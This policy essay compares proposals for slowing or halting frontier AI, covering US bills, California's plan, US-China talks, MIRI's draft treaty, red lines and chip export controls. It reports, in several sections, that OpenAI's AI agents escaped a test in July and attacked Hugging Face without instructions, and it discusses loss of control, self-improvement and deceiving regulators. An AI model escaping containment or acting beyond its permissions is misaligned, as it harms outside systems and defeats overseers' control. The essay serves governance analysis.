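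It would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. CAISI could place staff inside companies and would have a direct line to a senior official. It would write guidelines in advance on when automated research becomes too risky and what should happen then. American officials would try to develop similar guidelines with China through the two countries' existing AI dialogue.

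Written thresholds would give negotiators something specific to discuss, and the Chinese government could check whether American companies were reporting against them. But IFP says it is not arguing for using such guidelines yet. It also recommends stronger export controls on chips and chip-making machines to extend the American lead. The controls might give the United States more time to slow down, but China could reasonably see them as part of a race.

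### What the laws would compel

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the oldest of the federal bills compared here. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight.

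A halt agreement could reuse the testing office and its right to obtain a model's weights, which most auditors could not demand. The bill is weaker on models a company uses only internally, because its main prohibition applies to deployment.

The FRONTIER Act would impose broader reporting duties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, meet minimum requirements and undergo an annual independent audit. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, according to IFP.

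These duties would give an agreement a ready set of auditors and a channel for confidential reports. The threshold would be harder to reuse. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) puts it at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. Trahan's summary mentions a power to raise the threshold but none to lower it. Inspectors enforcing MIRI's limit would therefore need to monitor many developers who had never reported under the Act.

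Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would also pre-empt only weaker state laws, while the original would bar states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If Trahan's changes survive, they would make the bill much more useful for a halt, because auditors would have to learn to recognise AI research done by AI.

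The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reporting any internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research and development, according to IFP. An agreement could adopt this definition as a trigger for inspections, though "materially" would have to be defined by a number or a test.

States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to frontier developers. The California and New York laws require developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models used only internally, and California's protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. But IFP notes that neither the California law nor the New York law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. The laws provide definitions and a place to send reports, but an international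 agreement would need a much broader duty to report a loss of control.

California may soon go further. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, podcast host Wiblin describes recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency that would let California order a company to shut down a model if danger was imminent and the company was not already acting. State-licensed evaluators would supervise every large developer. Companies would have two days instead of 15 to report most incidents, and would have to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody.

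Each company would also report every quarter how it divided its computing power, and the state could cap the share that went to AI systems doing AI research. If a company had 100,000 chips and used 40,000 for this purpose, a 10 percent cap would make it move 30,000 to other work. Lifland prefers such limits to decisions about whether each model is safe enough, because a regulator can count computing power more easily than it can measure risk. Companies might still mislabel research, and a cap on the share would let the amount of computing power used for this research grow whenever they bought more chips.

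The quarterly accounts and the shutdown power are the parts of the plan most valuable to a halt agreement. Inspectors could compare the accounts with what they found in data centres, and lower the cap in stages. But the cap may be dropped. Wiblin reports that California's incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, endorsed the plan's standards, independent checks, incident reports and shutdown power, but did not mention the cap. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028 unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it urgent or the governor called a special session.

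The White House accord of September 2026 is not legally binding. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump. The companies accepted internal and external auditors, and the text leaves room for later regulation. A company that dismissed its auditor would break a promise to the president, which may be awkward but isn't illegal.

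| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it compels | What a halt agreement could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill | Federal testing before deployment, with access to code and weights | The testing office and its powers of access |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | Published frameworks, annual audits and incident reports | Auditors and confidential reports on internal use |
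| California and New York laws | Enacted | Published frameworks and incident reports | Definitions and reporting offices |
| California plan | Recommendations | Licensed evaluators, shutdown orders and a possible cap on AI research | The power to stop a model and the accounts of computing power |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing | Auditors, if companies give them real access |

The accord could still be useful while Congress debates. Companies that already host auditors would find a law requiring them easier to comply with, and legislators could see how the audits had worked. But Trump prefers "self-policing", and a company that wanted to avoid regulation could point to its auditors as evidence that a law was unnecessary.

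### Whether pacing leaves the race in place

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, says in an interview quoted by Common Dreams that nothing in Amodei's plan "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The table above supports his claim, since even with a 90-day wait, the time between models falls from five and a half months to one and a half. Sanders and Casar conclude that only a ban will be enough.

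Supporters of pacing can reply that the wait is one measure among several, and that the government could use its power to block models if the others proved inadequate. That reply depends on regulators knowing when a model is too dangerous. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell. They expect case-by-case approval to produce "safety-washing", in which companies continue as before with official approval. Pankit Desai, chief executive of the security company Sequretek, says in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that nobody can enforce Amodei's capability thresholds until the measures they need exist. Amodei admits that those measures are still in development.

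This is a serious weakness in the thresholds and in any power to block that relies on them. It matters much less for caps on computing power, and for waiting periods that apply to every new model. A legislator who accepted the criticism could start with those caps and waiting periods and add capability thresholds later, and would need much less cooperation from the companies in deciding what was safe.

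Chinese developers could keep going while American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If Chinese progress did not slow at all, the delays that Lifland projects would use up between about a third and three-quarters of a six- or seven-month lead. The United States therefore seems able to wait a modest time without an agreement and still keep some of its lead, but it could not do so with the much longer delays that Lifland thinks necessary.

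### Whether the rules suit the companies that endorse them

Critics also question the companies' motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted in June that Anthropic had called for a slowdown days after reportedly filing to go public. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted by Scientific American, did not believe the June call was genuine. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's second essay. The blog Tech Trenches reports that they rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, but acknowledges that an index provider was adding them that day, which would have raised demand anyway.

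A company could benefit from these rules even if its chief executive sincerely supported them, because a rich company can more easily pay for audits and evaluators that a smaller competitor might struggle to afford. But the FRONTIER Act's main duties apply only to large developers, defined by revenue and spending as well as computing power, so a start-up would not face them until it had grown considerably. The greater danger is that large companies, which know most about their own models, would persuade regulators to adopt standards the companies already meet.

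Amodei's essay, as quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes some terms that would burden Anthropic. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and says that complying with the regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with both points, though he considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate". Anthropic would probably not ask for either term if it only wanted protection from competitors and courts.

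The company's lobbying is harder to reconcile with the essay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies law and AI, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals, but he says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported is an industry draft from October, which would have let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Amodei now says passing his principles into law will be one of his top priorities. Bullock doubts it, and suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

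## Starting with talks and limited commitments between governments

A waiting period under American law would not slow a Chinese laboratory, and Chinese officials could not check whether American companies were observing it. Some researchers therefore think governments should start by dealing with each other. They see mutual suspicion as the main obstacle to a halt and would reduce it through exchanges so limited that neither side would lose much if the other cheated.

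### Why suspicion might come first

A confidence-building measure is a limited exchange, such as a hotline or advance notice of an activity, meant to reduce suspicion between states. It gives each side information it would otherwise have to guess and, over time, a record of whether the other keeps small promises.

Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and disrupted part of China's power grid. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the United States was attacking them. A call from Washington naming the company and the computers involved would help them stop the intrusion and might prevent retaliation. They would be more likely to believe the call if earlier reports over the same line had been accurate.

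The US government could use a hotline to tell another government about an incident only if it knew about it. A hotline therefore needs to be paired with a domestic reporting requirement broader than the one in California's or New York's law.

Trust in one area may also fail to carry over to another. A government that trusts its rival to report accidents can still expect it to race ahead on AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, suggests in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the United States and China begin with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, and build trust from there. He contrasts farm trade with AI and chip controls. On that view, AI is a poor place to start.

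### MIRI's six stages

An appendix to MIRI's draft agreement describes a route from first talks to a full halt. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and base the order of its steps on how states have built up transparency in other fields.

In stage one, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration promising not to use AI for certain banned purposes and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. Both governments begin tracking chips, declare some of what they find, and fund early research on verification.

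Stage two adds secure lines between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. Once a year, each government confidentially tells the other about its most consequential AI systems, including their purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centre locations, without sharing model weights or algorithms. Each also gives notice before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. Other countries start making voluntary disclosures in the same format.

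The scenario does not set a threshold for notices. If it were 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer using 100,000 H100s at a quarter of full speed would take about 47 days to reach it, so a notice on the first day would give the other government more than six weeks to ask questions. A missing notice would be harder to detect, because satellite images cannot show whether chips are being used for training or inference.

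The two countries negotiate binding limits in stage three, including a cap on training and the transfer of chips to monitored sites. They also test their methods for checking how chips are used. Testing first is sensible because a failure in a trial would do much less harm than one after both sides have stopped development. Stage four puts the full agreement into effect. In stage five, researchers use the time to work on alignment, and governments prepare for economic and political disruption. Stage six is the safe introduction of superintelligence.

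Only stages three and four limit AI development. A government could complete the first two and still let its companies train any model they liked. The later stages are also much more demanding, since a hotline needs only a few officials, while inspections would let a rival's experts into the country's most valuable data centres. Success in the early stages is therefore only weak evidence that the later ones will follow.

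### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed in September 2026. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), US and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round. 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* names Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as the leaders of the two sides. The presidents then announced the channel for serious incidents and a continuing dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026" while the Chinese State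 Council promised one "in November 2026".

It is unclear whether that exchange took place. In September, Bessent said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). Trump and Xi did discuss AI there on 19 November, and both governments may count that as the exchange. There seem to be no public reports of a separate session between officials, even though China's commerce ministry was willing to announce, on the day of the summit, that the countries' new Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November.

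Trump has not said when anyone would negotiate the guardrails that he and Xi agreed on, or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The understanding on military AI is also vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who approved 100 AI-selected targets in an hour would take part in every decision but have only 36 seconds for each, which may be less human involvement than most people would want.

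The same trip did produce a written statement on nuclear weapons. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. The leaders could evidently issue a joint statement when they wanted one, so they probably made no written commitment on AI because they had settled so little.

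The two countries have part of stage two of MIRI's scenario, the incident channel, but lack most of stage one. They have no joint declaration on cyberattacks, and neither has agreed to tell the other about its chips.

Placing the dialogue inside the trade talks involves senior leaders and gives them a reason to meet regularly. It also means that tariff disputes could disrupt the dialogue, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Bessent and He are economic officials, while the lines in MIRI's second stage would connect people who work on AI and cybersecurity. The channel will be little use in an emergency unless it has such people at both ends.

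### China's stated position

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Advocates of a halt use similar language about loss of control. But Xi did not propose to slow or stop development, and keeping AI under human control does not rule out building much more powerful systems.

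Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official account of the meeting, adds that the two sides will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". AI commitments could go into that plan, which would make them less dependent on trade.

China's older statements explain some of its conditions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed both exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. Beijing seems to prefer bodies that let it help write the rules and give developing countries access to the technology. It would probably be much less interested in a coalition that offered inspections without access.

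Chinese commentators also doubt American motives. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. The newspaper, which the Chinese Communist Party controls, rejects three-way nuclear negotiations as unfair and unrealistic because China has far fewer weapons than the United States or Russia. Chinese officials could raise the same objection to an early halt to AI development, which would leave American companies with better models and far more hardware. Negotiators might respond by offering Chinese users access to the best approved models, but American companies and security officials would dislike that.

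China's public statements could be sincere, or they could be an easy way to look responsible while its laboratories catch up. An offer to exchange lists of large data centres would help show which, because an insincere government would have much more to lose by accepting.

### The heads of state's call and the United Nations

Other governments have asked for more than the United States and China have agreed to. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed 22 signatories on 21 September. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Some accounts incorrectly give the number of countries as 22.

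The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

That last request resembles the start of a halt agreement, but it is only for a meeting, which is far from a decision to stop. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent from the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), so the call lacks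 the backing of the two governments whose companies lead the field.

The signatories have some leverage because they include the leaders of the Netherlands and Germany, home to ASML and Zeiss. These two countries could affect both superpowers by supplying chip-making equipment only to states that accept inspections. The call does not propose this, and either country would risk American or Chinese retaliation if it tried.

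The UN has so far contributed expertise and publicity. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes a week in September when the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that present safeguards were "unravelling". Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His opposition matters especially at the UN because the United States, like China, can veto a binding Security Council resolution.

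The scientific panel may be the most useful part of this work. It has published its first thematic brief, and Guterres has invited experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to contribute, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Governments that do not trust each other's scientists could at least argue from the same report. But a panel that depends on what companies choose to share will learn about an unreleased model late or not at all.

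### Red lines

Another approach would prohibit particular uses or behaviours of AI without setting general limits on training. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 asked governments to agree on such prohibitions. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). The signatories wanted an agreement by the end of 2026, but with a few weeks left, governments have not produced one.

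A red line on use restricts what people do with AI. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* (2025) gives the example of a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons. Governments can make such promises without slowing any AI lab, which explains why Trump and Xi could agree on something similar. Such promises would do little to prevent superintelligence.

A red line on behaviour restricts what an AI system may do, or be able to do, whatever its users intend. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five of these in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The other four covered seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously, and deceiving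 developers or regulators about any of these abilities. Participants included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada and Andrew Yao from China. Their agreement shows that experts on both sides can accept a common text, although they were not negotiating for their governments.

The line on self-improvement comes closest to a halt, since it concerns the process most likely to lead to superintelligence. But it has a large gap, because a company could comply by signing off on each round while AI systems did nearly all the work. To close it, negotiators would have to specify how much of the research people must do or understand, and inspectors would need the kind of access that the embedded evaluators want.

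Another problem with red lines on behaviour is that developers cannot prove what a system will never do. The sensible response is to require companies to show good evidence that a model will not cross a red line before they train or deploy it, which turns the red line into a licensing rule. That may be an improvement, but it loses most of the simplicity that attracted people to red lines.

A press release from the Global Call for AI Red Lines cites agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. But the UN failed to produce a binding treaty on cloning, even though nearly every government opposed creating cloned babies. Some states wanted to ban cloning for medical research as well, others refused, and in 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. This suggests keeping each red line narrow, so that a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons does not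 have to wait for agreement on AI self-improvement.

### A treaty that waits for a danger sign

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has proposed a conditional treaty. States would sign it now and continue developing AI, but would stop dangerous training if an agreed sign showed that systems were getting close to escaping human control. The halt would depend on the state of the technology, unlike Kennedy's promise on nuclear tests, which depended on what other states did.

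The treaty's advantage is that people who disagree about the danger can sign it. A minister who thinks superintelligence is near gets a commitment to stop, and one who thinks it is a fantasy should expect to give up almost nothing. The treaty would also give governments a reason to prepare inspections in advance, since they could not stop together without them.

Much depends on who decides that the danger sign has appeared, because the Observatory would rely on government AI safety institutes, and each institute answers to a state with an interest in the result. A state that was behind could call for a halt to stop its rival, and a leading state could deny that anything was wrong. The leading state might also announce a danger sign to keep the others behind, and China would have some reason to suspect this if the United States made the announcement.

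Even honest testers can disagree about whether a model has reached a treaty's threshold. Suppose the treaty applies once a model can complete half of a fixed set of research tasks, and a model has a 10 percent chance of completing each task on any one attempt. Testers who allow one attempt per task will report about 10 percent, while those who allow ten independent attempts will report about 65 percent, because the chance of failing all ten is about 35 percent. Only the second result would stop development. A treaty would have to specify the test in detail and let each side run it. Bessent expected the American and Chinese officials to exchange methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times, which would be a useful start even if neither country had a treaty in mind.

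MIRI's draft takes effect without waiting for a sign, but its process for handling suspected violations shows how hard it could be to reach a judgment. A state that suspects a violation notifies the other state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The governing council can then order a challenge inspection, and inspectors must get access within 24 hours. But the order requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory.

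During the five-day delay, 100,000 H100s running at a quarter of full speed could perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft's limit on training. Training a frontier model today seems to take about a hundred times as many, so the delay matters mainly if violators are improving a stolen frontier model.

Negotiators could make pausing the default. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours. A conditional treaty could begin a short pause as soon as any recognised institute reported the danger sign, and continue it unless most of the others found the report mistaken. False alarms would cost money, and states would try to limit them by restricting who could report. The procedure would also depend on governments being willing to use it, and by 2025 no member of the chemical treaty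 had requested a challenge inspection.

If the council cannot agree, MIRI's draft lets a state with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence act on its own, through cyber sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. The state would have to explain its action publicly, and the council would review it. Other members promise not to retaliate if the action is measured. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think deterrence is central to the agreement. The threat might deter a small country, but it is hard to believe that the United States or China would accept a strike on its own data centres because a treaty required it.

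Compliance would be hardest when the sign appeared, because the leading country would then be closest to whatever military and economic advantage it hoped for, and its companies would have invested the most. If states had agreed in 2025 to stop when AI agents broke into outside computers without instructions to do so, the July attack on Hugging Face would arguably have met the condition. A reluctant government could have answered that the agents were in a test and that the company had fixed the fault. Two months after the attack, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

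A signed commitment might still have changed that response. Officials who wanted to stop could have cited a legal obligation, and China could have offered to stop at the same time. This hope is reasonable if a government is already divided, but much weaker if its leaders have decided to race, since they could withdraw from the treaty or dispute the sign.

### Chip export controls

American export controls on AI chips, which prohibit some sales abroad or require a licence for them, may help to enforce a halt agreed with China but may also make China less willing to agree to one. MIRI's list of measures that governments could take today includes both AI hotlines with Beijing and keeping advanced chip supply chains in a small group of countries.

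The first argument for talks and limited commitments is that the United States has leverage over China. The best Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent thinks that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He is defending his own government's policy, but Fithian's observation that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI supports him. The United States could offer better chips in return for inspections. Selling them for money alone would waste that leverage. Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, with no mention of verification.

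Export controls also help inspectors count chips, because each licence adds to the record of where the chips went. A rule the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 would extend this record. HeadTopics reports that it requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

The rule is also meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres, and this could make chips harder to count. A rented chip sits in a commercial building in a third country, where the owner knows who is using it and an inspector could visit. A Chinese developer who loses access to it may turn to domestic or smuggled chips, which are much harder for outsiders to see. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into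 China by late 2025. A single project running all of them at a quarter of full speed could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 15 months at the lower figure, or seven weeks at the upper one. Legal sales would have left a record of those chips, but would also have given China more computing power.

There is some evidence that the controls deepen distrust. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new restrictions among the threats to a fragile détente. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so the Treasury, whose secretary leads the AI dialogue with China, also helped write the restrictions China most resents.

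The damage seems limited so far. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety. He also said the countries should manage differences they cannot yet resolve and prevent escalation. But calling for cooperation is easy, and resentment over chips could matter much more when American negotiators ask to inspect Chinese data centres. Chinese officials would then have reason to fear that the inspectors were also collecting information for the next round of controls.

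The effect on Chinese chipmaking is harder to isolate. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips, and Trump admits that if the United States does not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Beijing was subsidising its chip industry years before the main controls on AI chips began in October 2022, so it would have pursued its own designs anyway. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and gave Chinese manufacturers customers who could no longer rely on Nvidia. China orders few H200s even now that it can get licences for them, so loosening the controls now might do little to slow Chinese chipmaking, and offering H200s would win few concessions.

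American chips therefore provide less leverage in a negotiation as Chinese chips improve. Those improvements also add to the stock of chips that inspectors could count only with Beijing's help. Controls on chip-making machines may provide leverage for longer, since China has found it much harder to replace ASML's most advanced machines than to design processors. They would also do more to keep the world's chips countable, because they limit how many China can make as well as how many it can buy.

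A government that wanted a halt could keep the export controls and state publicly what would end them. It might license a fixed number of chips to any country that placed them in monitored data centres, and more once inspections had worked for a year. MIRI's draft similarly uses export controls to keep chips from states outside the agreement, and gives those inside access to AI infrastructure. China would have to believe that Washington would honour the offer, which will be difficult while Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead. If China expects the controls to last whatever it does, it has no reason to accept inspectors in exchange for lifting them.

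## The case against working toward a pause

Even if the United States and China found inspections they could both trust, a halt agreement would still need the approval of people who do not want one, including the American president. Some opponents reject the goal because they think the danger is exaggerated or that stopping would do more harm than continuing. Others think a halt is unattainable, whatever its merits. Better verification might persuade those who only doubt that a halt could work, but not those who think the danger is imaginary.

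### The Trump administration

President Trump rejects the goal. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing, he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The next day he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax". MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* reports that he thinks AI and data centres could drive more growth than oil, and that the government already has enough power over AI companies.

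Trump accepts some regulation, though he gave no details. He thinks that winning the race would itself help to address the risks, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). This view has some merit, because the leading country can set standards that others copy and use its better models for defence. But it holds only if the winner can control what it has built, and advocates of a pause doubt that it can.

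House Speaker Mike Johnson opposes a moratorium because he expects it would let China overtake the United States. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told companies to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that companies face enormous product liability if their models enable a damaging cyberattack.

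The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Sacks also suspects "regulatory capture", in which the leading companies obtain rules that hold back newer rivals. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. These two objections conflict, because the same rules could hardly both protect the leading companies and bankrupt them.

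Trump's formal policy dates from June, before the summer's hacking incidents. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) requires agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

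The order's clause against mandatory licensing limits only how officials may read the order, so Congress could still pass a licensing law.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, is closer to thinking a pause is unattainable. He has said there should be "rules and guardrails" for AI but calls efforts to slow it an "impossible endeavor".

### Safety work at the leading laboratories

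Amodei's objection is harder to dismiss because he agrees that the danger is serious. He gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Much of his disagreement with MIRI is therefore about how difficult alignment is, and further research could change either side's mind.

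His alternative is a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and competitors copy it, partly because they want to hire the same people. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have told them. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

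This is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report. It is much less plausible for giving up a lead of several months, because a competitor would probably gain more from the lead than it would lose in recruits. Amodei also admits that, although the leading company has the most influence over the others, being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Amodei calls today's models a "gold mine" of insight for safety researchers, but researchers could keep studying those models during a halt, so this is also a reason to stop now. He could answer that the most important faults will appear only in stronger models. Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest problems to appear in stronger models, but they see this as a reason to halt, because people might not be able to recover from a failure in such a model.

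Some laboratories hope that AI will do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if companies had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than they are now, but they would not rely on it. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need to trust these systems or have a way to get useful work from them without trusting them.

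Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing 50 kilometres an hour, but revised this to 85 after the second essay. He thinks the driver has to stop, because nobody knows where the edge is. Amodei's plan depends on tests and evaluators finding the edge in time.

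### Gradual adaptation

Other researchers expect society to adapt to AI as it has to earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change society over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They want governments to make society more resilient, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters worse by concentrating power. Rapid improvement in models since then does not refute their argument, which is mainly about adoption. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, before any customer had adopted them.

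In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, published by the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend resilience for military reasons. They propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter adversaries' AI-enabled forces, whatever course the technology takes. Their strategy does not aim to win the AI race or limit its pace.

Scher and colleagues approve of defensive technology but doubt it would be enough. Some weapons that AI makes possible, perhaps biological ones, may be cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defence is possible, attackers may have a head start. For example, models that can attack a power grid could exist before anyone has used similar models to secure it.

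### Delayed benefits

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, so he feels the harm of delay personally. MIRI's draft would preserve some of the benefits, since it allows existing models and specialised medical AI, but people would lose any benefits that depend on general systems much better than today's.

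Whether a pause would save lives overall depends on how dangerous advanced AI is, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, a ten-year pause would lead to 60 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would have to lower the chance of human extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives on average. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the pause would have to lower that chance by 3.75 points.

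Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10 percent. If the risk is that high, even a reduction of 3.75 percentage points seems possible with an effective pause. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should oppose the pause, at least if they count only people alive today.

### A rival state gains the lead

Trump and Johnson worry about losing to China. Anthropic argues, in a paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, that democracies must lead in AI because the countries that lead can shape its rules. Anthropic attributes the democracies' current advantage in computing power partly to export controls.

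Advocates of a halt largely accept this argument against one country pausing alone. Scher and colleagues think that even a joint American and Chinese pause would probably gain only a couple of years unless the two countries enforced it on everyone else.

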